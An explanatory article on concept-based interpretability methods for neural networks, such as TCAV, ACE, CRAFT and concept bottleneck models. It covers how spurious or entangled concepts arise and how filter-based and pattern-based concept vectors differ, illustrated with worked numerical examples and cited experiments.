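# Concept-based explanations of neural networks, and what to do when the concepts are spurious

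## How a network is explained through named concepts

Concept-based explanations describe how a trained neural network reaches its outputs in terms of concepts, which are properties that people can name and recognise in an input, such as stripes on an animal, a ruler in a photograph or the sex of a person in a census record. Older methods mostly explain outputs in terms of the raw input. A saliency map, for instance, colours each pixel of an image by how strongly the output depends on it, which shows where the evidence is but not what it is. A concept-based explanation such as "the output for 'zebra' rises with stripes" is closer to how a zoologist or a physician would argue, and it can cover a whole class of images at once. But the network has no entry for the word "stripes", so someone has to connect the word to numbers inside the network, a step that a saliency map does not need. The value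 of the explanation depends on how accurate that connection is.

### Layers, activations and gradients

A neural network that classifies images is a chain of functions called layers. The image enters as a list of pixel values, each layer turns its input list into a new one, and the last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The network predicts the class with the largest logit. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A layer with m units produces m activations, so we can picture its response to an image as a point in m-dimensional space.

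To study one layer, an analyst cuts the network in two at that layer. The lower part, f, turns an input x into activations f(x). The upper part, h, turns activations into the logit of the class under study, say "zebra". The gradient of h, ∇h, is a list of m numbers, one for each activation. Each number is the rate at which the logit changes as that activation rises slightly while the others stay fixed. In a layer with two activations, a gradient of (1, −1) means that the logit rises with the first activation and falls equally fast with the second.

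Concept methods also use linear classifiers. A linear classifier sorts points into two groups by checking whether a weighted sum, w · a + b, is positive. The boundary between the groups is flat (a line in two dimensions, a hyperplane in more), and the weight vector w, called the normal, is perpendicular to it.

Worst-group accuracy, meaning a classifier's accuracy in the subgroup where it does worst, matters for everything that concerns unwanted concepts. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 photographs of skin lesions, and physicians laid a ruler beside most of the malignant ones. The set has 450 malignant lesions with a ruler and 50 without, and 50 benign lesions with a ruler and 450 without. A classifier that relies on the ruler might get 98% right in both large groups, 60% right among the benign lesions with a ruler and 40% right among the malignant lesions without one. Its overall accuracy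 is then 93.2%, but its worst-group accuracy is only 40%. Computing worst-group accuracy requires someone to know which photographs show a ruler, so it works only for concepts that somebody has already thought of and labelled.

### Testing with concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), the procedure that most later work extends or criticises. TCAV works on a trained network without retraining. The analyst defines a concept by providing examples of it, so the concept need not be one of the network's classes or appear in the labels of its training data.

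For "striped", the analyst gathers photographs of striped things as concept examples and random photographs as counterexamples. The number of concept examples can be small. Kim and colleagues used 30 images per concept from a search engine in one test, and Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, put the average at about 50 per concept in Broden, a widely used collection of images with concept labels. The analyst then runs both sets through the network up to the chosen layer and trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the striped images from those of the random ones. The concept activation vector (CAV), here called v, is the unit-length normal to the classifier's decision boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

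The analyst can also choose the counterexamples deliberately. If they are dotted and meshed textures instead of random photographs, the resulting vector separates stripes from other textures rather than from images in general. Kim and colleagues call this a relative CAV. A CAV encodes a contrast, so its meaning depends on the counterexamples as much as on the concept examples.

A vector can be computed faster without a classifier, by subtracting the average activation of the random images from that of the concept images. *FastCAV* (2025) instead subtracts the average activation of all the images, concept and random together, which gives a vector that points in the same direction and differs only in length. Using this vector in place of the usual classifier's gave similar TCAV explanations, and Wenkmann and Garreau cite an average speed-up of about 46 times.

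If the classifier is accurate on images it has not seen, the concept is decodable, meaning it can be read from the activations. Kim and colleagues tested this on held-out examples and found that colours were decodable throughout the network, while objects and people became easier to decode in later layers. But a network can carry information that has no effect on its output. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) treats the classifier's accuracy as evidence of whether the network encodes a concept, and uses a separate calculation to assess whether the prediction uses it.

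That calculation is a directional derivative. Take one zebra image x, move its activations a tiny distance ε along v, and record how fast the zebra logit changes:

S(x) = limit, as ε → 0, of [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The dot at the end is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. If S(x) is positive, a small push towards "striped" raises the zebra logit for this image. The TCAV score is the share of images in the class for which S(x) is positive. A score near 1 means the push raises the logit for almost every image in the class, a score near 0 means it hardly ever does, and a score near 0.5 means it doesn't consistently raise or lower the logit.

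A layer with two activations is enough to show the arithmetic. Let v = (0.8, 0.6), and let the class consist of four images with the gradients below. The last column repeats the calculation with v′ = (0.6, 0.8), a slightly different vector that another set of random photographs might have produced.

| Image | Gradient | S with v = (0.8, 0.6) | S with v′ = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
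| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| TCAV score | | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With v, three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75. With v′, only about 16 degrees away, the third image's sensitivity changes sign and the score falls to 0.50, the value that indicates no consistent influence. The score also ignores the size of the sensitivities. If every sensitivity in the third column were a hundred times smaller, the score would still be 0.75. Kim and colleagues noted that one could use a measure that takes magnitude into account. The share of positive signs had the advantage of being easy to read.

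### Telling a concept from a random direction

Any two sets of images give some vector, even two sets picked at random, so a single score proves little. Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new random set each time, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. They halve the usual significance threshold (a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses) and drop any concept that does not pass. In one layer of an image classifier, this removed a high score for "dotted" in the zebra class.

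With so many runs, though, the test can detect very small effects. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the mean over 500 runs is about 0.0045, and a mean score of 0.52 passes easily. Passing means that the score reliably differs from 0.5, not that the concept matters much to the prediction.

Using 0.5 as the baseline assumes that meaningless vectors would score 0.5. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) measure the baseline instead in *Explaining Explainability*. They train about 30 CAVs per concept, train further CAVs on pairs of random sets, and compare the two collections of scores using Welch's t-test (which allows the two groups to have different variances) at a threshold of 0.01. The measured baseline is often very close to 0.5, but not always. A sensitivity of exactly zero counts as "not positive", so even random vectors would score below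 0.5 in a layer where many sensitivities are zero. Comparing with random CAVs takes little extra work and avoids having to assume a baseline.

Adding random examples makes the CAV more stable, but often not the TCAV score. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that, when the concept examples stay fixed and the number N of random examples grows, the variance of the CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They tested this on images, tabular records, text and models that combine images with text, varying N from 10 to 300 and training 50 CAVs at each value. The variance of the sensitivities fell at the same rate, but the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant in most settings. They attribute this to inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero, as in the third row of the table. These sensitivities keep changing sign however precise the CAV becomes, and each change alters the count used to calculate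 the score. They warn that an analyst could get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

They therefore advise anyone who needs the vector, for example to remove a bias from a model, to use all the random examples for one CAV and compute it as the difference of averages. For the score, they advise splitting the examples into several modest sets and averaging the resulting scores, because the variance of an average falls with the number of runs.

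Schnoor and colleagues agree with the diagnosis but reject the advice about scores. Training on smaller sets makes the vectors noisier, so sensitivities change sign more often and the average score drifts towards 0.5 even for a concept with a real effect. They propose training one CAV on all available examples and replacing the hard count with a soft one. An input with sensitivity S contributes Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and α sets its steepness. A strongly positive sensitivity still counts as nearly 1, but one near zero counts as about 0.5. In the example above, with α = 2, the soft score falls from 0.66 with v to 0.63 with v′, while the hard count falls from 0.75 to 0.50.

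One choice of α reproduces the mean of the many-run score with no larger variance. Another gives the probability that the underlying sensitivity is positive, given the noisy estimate; for a whole class, this requires first dividing each image's sensitivity by its own standard deviation. Both results assume that, for a fixed input, the sensitivity is normally distributed across CAVs. Wenkmann and Garreau's theorem supports that assumption when N is large, but the assumption is less secure with a few dozen examples. The two papers disagree less than their recommendations suggest, because an analyst has good reason to average over runs when using the hard count and to skip averaging when using the soft count. Both approaches improve repeatability, but even a perfectly repeatable vector can respond to something other than stripes.

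### Finding concepts first and naming them afterwards

TCAV can only test concepts that occur to the analyst. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, saw this as its main limit, since the space of possible concepts has no clear boundary and people may pick the wrong ones. Their method, ACE, looks for recurring parts in images of one class. It cuts each image into segments at three resolutions (15, 50 and 80 segments) so that it can capture textures, object parts and whole objects. It resizes every segment, passes it through the network and clusters the segments by the distance between their activations. It then discards segments that fit their cluster badly, treats each remaining cluster as examples of one concept and computes a TCAV score for that concept.

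ACE produces a set of image fragments with a number attached, and the people who look at the fragments supply the words. In 2019 Ghorbani and colleagues tested how far people agree on those words by asking 30 participants to describe clusters in one word. On average 56% chose the most frequent word or a synonym of it, and the two most frequent words covered 77% of the answers. For one cluster, 19 participants wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These are different concepts, and an auditor would draw different conclusions from them. In another task, participants picked the odd image out of six correctly 99% of the time with ACE's clusters and 97% of the time with concepts labelled by hand. The fragments in a cluster clearly look alike to people, but these results don't show whether the network groups them by the property that people notice.

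Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, objected to several parts of this design. Each segment can belong to only one cluster, the filler around a resized segment can distort the activations, and the user has to choose a layer in advance. CRAFT replaces clustering with a matrix factorisation. It collects the images that the model assigns to a class, including those it assigns wrongly, because the aim is to understand the model and not the labels. It takes random crops, records their activations as the rows of a matrix A, and searches for two smaller matrices U and W with no negative entries such that

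A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U gives the amounts of the concepts in one crop. For example, if the two concept vectors are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1), a crop with amounts 2 and 1 has activations (2, 3, 5). Because no entry of U or W is negative, concepts can only add to one another, and a crop can contain several of them at once.

When a concept seems to mix several things, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and repeats the factorisation at an earlier layer, where the network may still represent those things separately. CRAFT ranks concepts by total Sobol indices instead of TCAV's directional derivatives, which Fel and colleagues consider noisy in layers far from the output. These indices come from sensitivity analysis and attribute variation in the output to each concept, including variation that arises only in combination with other concepts.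 According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), Sobol indices gave better estimates of which concepts matter in tests on more than 100,000 images, where the experimenters added or deleted concepts and observed the output. ACE also remains in use. In 2025, *FastCAV* tested its faster-to-compute concept vectors in ACE and found them suitable.

A person names each of CRAFT's concepts by looking at the crops with the highest amounts of it, which involves a lot of interpretation. In an example from Fel and colleagues, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel", and CRAFT traced the error mainly to two concepts, which the researchers named "dirt" and "ski pants". The name "ski pants" comes from the training images, in which people clearing snow tend to wear them, but the astronaut's suit activated the same vector. "Thick padded trousers" would have fitted both cases,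 and so might some description that no one would think of.

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers apply mostly to language models, pursue a related idea with far more concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rebuild the activations a of the first. It computes a long list of feature values z = ReLU(Ea + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and reconstructs the activations as â = Dz + c. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features:

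‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The penalty keeps most features at zero for any one input, and each column of D is a candidate concept vector. Such a dictionary may contain many thousands of features, often more than the layer has activations, whereas CRAFT extracts far fewer concepts than the layer has activations. People rarely name every feature in such a dictionary themselves. They commonly give another language model the texts that activate a feature most strongly and have it write a short label. The label summarises these strongest cases and can miss what the feature does at lower values.

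### Models with a layer of concepts

The methods so far explain a network that already exists. A concept bottleneck model builds the concepts into the prediction itself. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) gives the structure in a compact form. A first part, h, maps an input x to k concept scores between 0 and 1, and a second part, g, maps those k scores to the logits of the classes:

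x → h(x) = (c₁, …, cₖ) → g(c₁, …, cₖ)

(Here h is the lower part of the model; in TCAV it is the upper part.) In the standard version, the user lists the concepts and supplies training data in which each input is labeled with its class and with a yes or no for every concept. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes the middle layer as having one unit per concept, so a physician can read off what each named concept contributed.

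A melanoma model might have three concepts and a linear second part. For one photograph, it scores "irregular border" at 0.9, "blue-white veil" at 0.2 and "ruler" at 0.8, and the weights for "malignant" are 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. The logit is 1.8 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 2.9, of which the ruler contributes 0.8. A user can calculate this contribution without a directional derivative or significance test, and can remove it by setting the ruler's weight to zero.

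Training a concept bottleneck model requires someone to label every training input for every concept. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) credits Koh and colleagues (2020) with first showing that one can turn any deep image classifier into such a model, and notes that language models have since taken over part of the labelling. Post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which appeared in 2023, avoid this labelling by keeping an existing network and using CAVs to build the concept layer, so the user needs only some example images for each concept. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024), Schrodi, Schur and colleagues instead fill the layer with concepts that an algorithm discovers, arguing that a list written in advance assumes what the network encodes. Their version narrows the accuracy gap to ordinary networks and uses fewer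 concepts, but it brings back the problem of naming the concepts that the algorithm discovers.

In a model of this kind, the concept scores affect the prediction because the second part receives no other input, but a score may not measure the property it is named after. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that a model with random words in place of its concepts can reach similar accuracy. The second part can evidently make good use of scores with meaningless labels, so high accuracy is not evidence that the labels are right.

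### Three situations that people call "spurious"

A spurious concept, in the strict sense, is one that predicts the label in the training data but that a domain expert rejects as a reason for it. An analyst who runs TCAV on a melanoma classifier and gets a score of 0.9 for "ruler" may report a spurious concept even when the model does not rely on one.

The classifier may really use the ruler, so that its malignancy logit rises when a ruler is in the picture, which a dermatologist would say is wrong. Ghorbani and colleagues found something like this in 2019 in a standard image classifier, where the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They looked at 50 training images of the class and saw a jersey in 48. When they pasted fragments of the class's important concepts at random places on a blank image, jerseys seemed to be enough for the network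 to classify the result as basketball. This test is stronger evidence than a score alone because it changes the input and observes the prediction, although a blank image with scattered fragments is very different from the training images. In such cases the explanation is correct, and the remedy is to change the model, either by using different training data or by removing the concept from its computation.

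The explanation may also report a concept that the model barely uses. This can easily happen with the TCAV score, because it counts the images for which the concept has a positive effect, however small. If moving along the ruler vector raises the logit by only 0.001 per unit for every image in the class, the score is 1.0 and stable enough to pass the significance test. Schnoor and colleagues' calibrated score does not help, since it measures confidence in the sign. The analyst needs an explanation that measures how much the output changes when the ruler appears or disappears. Retraining the classifier would waste effort and might damage it.

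The vector may also stand for something other than its name. If the concept examples for "ruler" all come from one clinic, they may share a camera, a lighting set-up or a preference for large lesions, and the linear classifier can use any of these. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) learned two vectors for each of 32 concepts in one fixed network, using a different collection of labelled images for each vector. The vectors separated their own examples well, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For "box" it was 0.086, so the two vectors cannot both be the direction of "box". Nicolson and colleagues added in 2024 that the choice of counterexamples can also change a CAV's meaning substantially, and Wenkmann and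 Garreau still listed the dependence on example images among the method's open problems in 2025. The remedy is to use concept examples that are more varied and closer to the network's training images, and to match them with the counterexamples so that the concept is the main difference between the two sets.

It can be hard to tell whether a high TCAV score reflects the network or the concept vector. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes in which only triangles were red, and then examined the class "striped triangles". Stripes and triangles got high TCAV scores, as they should, but so did red, which is not part of the class definition. Red did not get a high score in a version of the data that paired every colour with every shape. Nicolson and colleagues attribute the high score to the CAV for red, which they say also points partly towards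 "triangle" because red and triangles occurred together in training. They think the network probably did not use red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles.

Perfect accuracy on images like those in the dataset doesn't show whether the network uses color to identify triangles. Everything red in that dataset is a triangle, so a network could count red as additional evidence for a triangle and never make a mistake. Testing for this would require showing the network a combination that the training data excluded, such as a red striped square, and checking whether the logit for "striped triangle" is higher than for a blue striped square.

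## Why a concept's name, its direction and the model's reasons can differ

As with the high score for "red", the result of any concept-based explanation might come from the vector rather than the network. Suppose a dermatologist reads that a network's melanoma output rises with "irregular border". She can take this as a statement about melanoma only if four assumptions hold. The example images must differ systematically only in their borders, the layer must encode borders as a direction, the network must use the border information that an analyst can decode, and the list of concepts must cover what the network uses. Each assumption is convenient and often roughly true, but simple cases show how each can fail.

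### What the explanation assumes

The labels on the concept examples are the only link between a word and the activations, so the analyst has to assume that they mark the concept alone. Suppose the photographs with irregular borders also differ from the others in a property z, such as the camera. If the two properties have additive effects on the activations, the average difference between the two groups is

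Δ = u_border + β u_z

where u_border and u_z are the movements in activation space that the properties cause, and β is the difference in how often z occurs in the two groups. If 80% of the irregular-border photographs and 20% of the others come from one camera, β is 0.6, and the vector named "irregular border" contains 60% of the camera's effect. Adding photographs from the same sources makes the vector more stable but leaves β where it was.

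Analysts assume that a concept is a direction partly because the last layer of a classifier is linear, so whatever raises a logit there does so along a direction. Earlier layers may not represent concepts this way. For example, if a concept is present at the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both groups average (0, 0), so the difference of averages is zero. No straight line separates the groups, although a small non-linear network could. A concept may also need several directions. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) studies conceptors, which are matrices that keep the directions in which a concept's examples vary most and damp the rest, and finds that the extra directions capture variation that a single difference of averages misses. Analysts can also find a direction where none exists. With 100 example images and 512 activations, a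 flat boundary can separate almost any split of the images into two groups, even a random one, so only accuracy on new images is evidence that the direction represents the concept.

An analyst may be able to decode information that the network doesn't use, because training rewards a network for keeping useful information but doesn't always remove the rest. TCAV tests whether the network uses a concept by taking a derivative, which measures only the effect of a very small change in the activations. Suppose the logit is the smaller of a₁ and 1, and the concept raises a₁ from 0 to 3. At a₁ = 3 the derivative is zero, so TCAV finds no influence, yet removing the concept would lower the logit from 1 to 0.

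Concept-based explanations assume that a short list of concepts is enough, for the practical reason that a person has to be able to read it. If the list omits something the network uses, the explanation may attribute its effect to a listed concept. Suppose the logit is 2 × border + 3 × ruler, the list contains only "border", and the ruler variable rises by 0.8 on average when the border variable rises by 1. Predicting the logit from "border" alone gives a coefficient of 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4, more than twice the true value. A dermatologist would find this explanation plausible, so she has little reason to look for the ruler.

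### Classifier weights and the concept's direction

Even with perfect examples and a perfectly linear layer, the usual CAV can point the wrong way. Let a layer have two activations:

a₁ = c + n
a₂ = n

Here c is the amount of the concept and n is a distractor, a property that varies independently of c, such as background brightness. Subtracting the second activation from the first recovers c exactly, so the best linear classifier has the weights (1, −1). The weight of −1 serves only to cancel the brightness in a₁, since a₂ contains no c. Adding one unit of the concept to an image without changing the brightness raises a₁ by 1 and leaves a₂ the same. The concept therefore moves activations along (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away from the classifier's weights.

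*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) calls (1, 0) the encoding direction and (1, −1) the decoding direction, a distinction it takes from 2014 work by Haufe and colleagues on classifiers of brain-imaging data. A decoding direction has to be insensitive to the distractor, which moves activations along (1, 1). The direction (1, −1) meets this requirement because its dot product with (1, 1) is zero.

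TCAV is meant to measure how the output changes when the concept increases, which depends on how the model encodes the concept, but its standard vector is a decoding direction. Suppose a model's logit is a₂. Adding the concept doesn't change the logit, whose gradient is (0, 1). But the unit-length CAV is (0.71, −0.71), so the sensitivity is −0.71 for every input and the TCAV score is 0. An analyst would wrongly report that the concept consistently lowers the output. Repeating the procedure with new random images won't reveal the error, because the classifier finds roughly the same weights each time. TCAV can also miss a concept that matters. If the logit is a₁ + a₂, one unit of the concept raises it by 1, but the gradient (1, 1) is perpendicular to the CAV, so the sensitivity is zero.

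For a least-squares classifier with a penalty λ on large weights, the weights are proportional to

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ cov(a, c)

where cov(a, c) lists the covariance of each activation with the concept, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and I is the identity matrix. In the example, cov(a, c) already points along (1, 0), and multiplying by the inverse matrix turns it away. If c and n both have variance 1, the weights point along (1, −1) for λ = 0, along (2, −1) for λ = 1 and along (11, −1) for λ = 10. These vectors are 45, 27 and 5 degrees from the true direction, so a technical setting can decide what the analyst reports about the concept.

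A more accurate classifier can have a direction that matches the concept less well. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) illustrates this with two groups of points whose noise becomes increasingly correlated across activations. The classifier's weights rotate away from the difference between the group averages as its accuracy rises. The weights align with that difference only when the noise is equally large in every direction. An analyst who picks the most accurate of several CAVs may therefore pick the one that points furthest from the concept.

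The units of a₁ also affect the angle between the classifier's weights and the concept's direction. If a₁ is multiplied by 1,000, the classifier needs only a thousandth of its former weight there, while the concept moves a₁ a thousand times further, so the angle grows from 45 degrees to almost 90. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proved this inverse scaling for logistic regression without a penalty and noted that people who train CAVs commonly skip the rescaling that would reduce the problem. They also proved that rotated noise tilts the weights of logistic regression and, given enough examples, of support vector machines (SVMs), the usual classifier for CAVs. The training objective rewards only separating the groups, and a tilted vector does this better because it keeps the average gap between them while reducing the scatter around it.

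The gap is large in some real networks too. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the weights of 150 linear classifiers with their covariance-based directions. The classifiers separate "recovering" from "failed" internal states in two language models. The median cosine similarity between the weights and the covariance-based direction was 0.30 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B, which correspond to angles of more than 70 degrees. The weights also varied more with the training questions. Across five versions of each classifier, the least similar pair of weight vectors had a median similarity of 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other, compared with 0.99 for the covariance-based direction.

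### Using the pattern instead of the weights

Pahde and colleagues propose to use the covariance itself. They call the classifier's weights a filter and define the pattern-based CAV as

v = cov(a, c) / var(c)

A filter is a combination of activations that predicts the concept, whereas a pattern describes how each activation changes with the concept. In the example, a₁ has covariance var(c) with the concept and a₂ has covariance zero, so dividing by var(c) gives the pattern (1, 0), which is correct. If the label is yes or no and a share p of the images has the concept, each activation's covariance with the label is p(1 − p) times the difference between its averages for images with and without the concept. The label's variance is also p(1 − p), so the pattern is the difference between those averages.

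This is the same direction as the fast vector from the previous section. *FastCAV* found similar TCAV explanations with both kinds of vector. That result and the 45-degree example can both be right, because the difference between the vectors depends on the noise in the layer and on the classifier's penalty.

To measure alignment in trained networks, Pahde and colleagues used concepts that they could add or remove. They put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a collection of skin photographs, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group of a bone-age dataset. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by one body part, with the other parts chosen at random. For each image, they computed the activations with and without the concept and took the difference as the true direction. The pattern had a significantly higher cosine similarity to this direction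 than the SVM's weights did in all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG-16 network and on all three datasets. The SVM was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

The comparison somewhat favours patterns, because it judges vectors against the difference between activations with and without the concept, which is what a pattern estimates. That standard is still fair for TCAV, which is supposed to predict what happens when the concept is added. The bird experiment tests the effect on TCAV scores more directly. A network can recognise these birds only by the defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. In VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, patterns gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible. Scores from filters fell short of this, and for some wing concepts, noise in irrelevant parts of the image made the total sensitivity negative. Most of the filters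 had classified more than 90% of new images correctly, so checking their accuracy would not have revealed the error. In ResNet-18, every kind of vector gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible.

A wrong direction also does harm when used to repair a network. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned networks with a penalty, (∇h(f(x)) · v)², which is large when the output changes along v. In the two-activation example, using the filter as v makes this penalty zero for the gradient (1, 1), so a network could avoid the penalty and still rely on the artifact. It would also penalise a network with the gradient (0, 1), which does not use the artifact. The table shows accuracy on skin photographs after the researchers added the timestamp to every test image.

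| Network | No correction | SVM filter | Best of four filters | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The pattern made a large difference in VGG-16, and accuracy on clean images there fell only from 0.82 to 0.80. In the other networks, its lead over the best filter was between 0.01 and 0.05, and was not statistically significant in ResNet-50 or the Vision Transformer. For real band-aids in the skin photographs, the choice of vector hardly affected accuracy, and the band-aids had barely reduced the uncorrected networks' accuracy. In an earlier version of the paper, the best filter did better than the pattern when Pahde and colleagues corrected a ResNet-18 trained on the brightened X-rays. Accuracy on the biased test was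 0.74 with the filter and 0.67 with the pattern. They suspected that other relevant signals were correlated with the artifact's direction.

Filters are still better for deciding whether an image contains a concept, because they are trained to do that. Pahde and colleagues recommend them for post-hoc concept bottleneck models, whose final classifier depends on accurate concept scores and can compensate for a tilted direction.

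### When another property varies with the concept

The pattern was right in the example because n was independent of c. Now let the two go together, so that n rises by 0.5 on average when c rises by 1. We can write n = 0.5c + e, where e is the part of n that is unrelated to the concept. The activations become

a₁ = c + n = 1.5c + e
a₂ = n = 0.5c + e

and the pattern is (1.5, 0.5). It has absorbed half of the distractor's direction (1, 1), exactly as the formula with β predicts. Adding the concept while keeping n fixed would still move activations along (1, 0). For the model whose logit is a₂, the results are as follows.

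| Direction, scaled to length 1 | Vector | Sensitivity of the model |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of the concept | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Filter | (0.71, −0.71) | −0.71 |
| Pattern, n independent of c | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Pattern, n rises with c | (0.95, 0.32) | 0.32 |

The pattern's error is smaller than the filter's, but the TCAV score doesn't depend on size. The score is now 1 instead of 0, so the analyst would report that the concept always raises the output. Seeing the two vectors give opposite signs would at least let her know that something is wrong.

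No other formula can fix this from the same data, because a different network could produce identical labels and activations. A second network might encode the concept along (1.5, 0.5), with unrelated noise e in both activations. Its activations would also be 1.5c + e and 0.5c + e, yet adding the concept alone would move the activations along (1, 0) in the first network and (1.5, 0.5) in the second. To tell the networks apart, the analyst needs information that the labels for c do not contain. She could label n too and regress the activations on both properties, which gives (1, 0) for the concept in the first network. She could also choose examples with the same average n in both groups, or edit images to change c without changing n, but all these options require her to have thought of n.

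This is one cause of entanglement, where the vector for one concept also responds to another, as the vector for "red" did to triangles. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) points out that the standard ways of computing both filters and patterns treat each concept in isolation, so they do nothing to separate the vectors of correlated concepts.

### Using the class label to clean the concept labels

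A causal model can supply some of the missing information if its assumptions are true. Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, developed such a method for concept bottleneck models. The problem they address starts when people label the concepts. In one photograph of a Pelagic cormorant, an annotator was certain that the bird had a green back, although the average rating for the species was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute this to the colour of the image and reflections. A network that learns to predict such ratings from images will learn to respond to the lighting.

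Their model describes how the data arise. The class label y (the species) determines the genuine concepts d, apart from some noise. Hidden circumstances u, such as the light, then affect both the recorded concept labels c and the image x:

d = f₁(y) + noise
c = d + h(u)
x = f₂(u, d) + f₃(y) + noise

The method borrows the idea of an instrumental variable from statistics. An instrument is a quantity that is related to the variable of interest but independent of the confounder. Bahadori and Heckerman use the class label as the instrument and assume that u is independent of y. The average concept label within a class is then

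E[c | y] = f₁(y) + a constant

because the hidden circumstances contribute the same amount to every class. In practice, the analyst replaces each image's concept label with the average for its class, trains a network to predict these averages from images, and trains the second part of the model to predict the class from the result. The term f₃(y) in the equation for x allows images to contain information about the class that the listed concepts miss, so the method does not require a complete list.

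Bahadori and Heckerman tested the method in 2020 on simulated data and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with labels for 312 concepts. In the simulation, ordinary training stayed biased no matter how many examples it had, while the new method recovered the true concepts better. It recovered them perfectly only when it had enough data and the confounder's effects were at right angles to the label's. In the bird data, 112 of the 312 concepts were easier to predict from the image than from the species. This is consistent with circumstances such as light affecting the ratings, but noise could also cause it. The ten concepts with the largest gap were all colours. The method raised the share of photographs with the correct species among the model's top five guesses from 39.5% to 49.3%. The new model also kept more of its initial accuracy when the researchers removed the concepts that each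 model ranked as least important and retrained the second part.

The simulated data satisfy the assumption that u is independent of the label, so that test doesn't show whether the assumption holds in practice. It usually fails for spurious concepts, because they predict the label by definition, and the method removes disturbances that are unrelated to the label. Suppose annotators overrate a border's irregularity by 0.2 whenever a ruler lies beside the lesion. If rulers appear in half of the photographs in each class, both class averages rise by 0.1 and the difference between them is unaffected. If rulers appear in 90% of malignant and 10% of benign cases, the averages rise by 0.18 and 0.02, which leaves a false difference of 0.16 in the supposedly clean concept.

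Class averages also discard differences between images of the same class. This may be tolerable with 200 species, but with only "malignant" and "benign", each concept has just two possible averages, so predicting any concept from an image amounts to predicting malignancy on a different scale. The concept scores would rise and fall together and explain nothing about a particular lesion. Part of the gain in bird accuracy may also come from a form of leakage, in which information about the label passes through the scores of named concepts, since the new concept labels are functions of the species.

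Bahadori and Heckerman suggest using the cleaned labels for TCAV too, but their experiments cover only concept bottleneck models. In 2025, Pahde and colleagues still listed separating correlated concept directions as future work.

### Whether the concepts cover what the model uses

A set of concepts is complete to the extent that someone could reproduce the model's outputs from the concept scores alone. ConceptSHAP, a method from 2020 that searches for a complete set, measures this as

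(accuracy from concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance)

If a two-class model is 90% accurate, predictions from its concepts are 80% accurate and guessing is 50% accurate, completeness is (80 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 0.75. TCAV has no comparable measure. It scores one concept at a time, so an analyst with five high scores still doesn't know whether a sixth concept matters more than all of them.

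To measure completeness, researchers need a surrogate, a calculation that turns concept scores back into a prediction. The choice of surrogate can determine the result. At the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026, Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argued that automatically found concepts had scored high on faithfulness, meaning agreement with the model's own computation, partly because the surrogates were too powerful. The measure that came with ICE, a matrix-factorisation method similar to CRAFT, rebuilds the layer's activations from the concept scores and runs the rest of the original network on them. ConceptSHAP's measure trains an additional small network, with about a million parameters, to do the rebuilding. The user sees only pictures of the concepts and a number for the importance of each, and neither surrogate uses those numbers.

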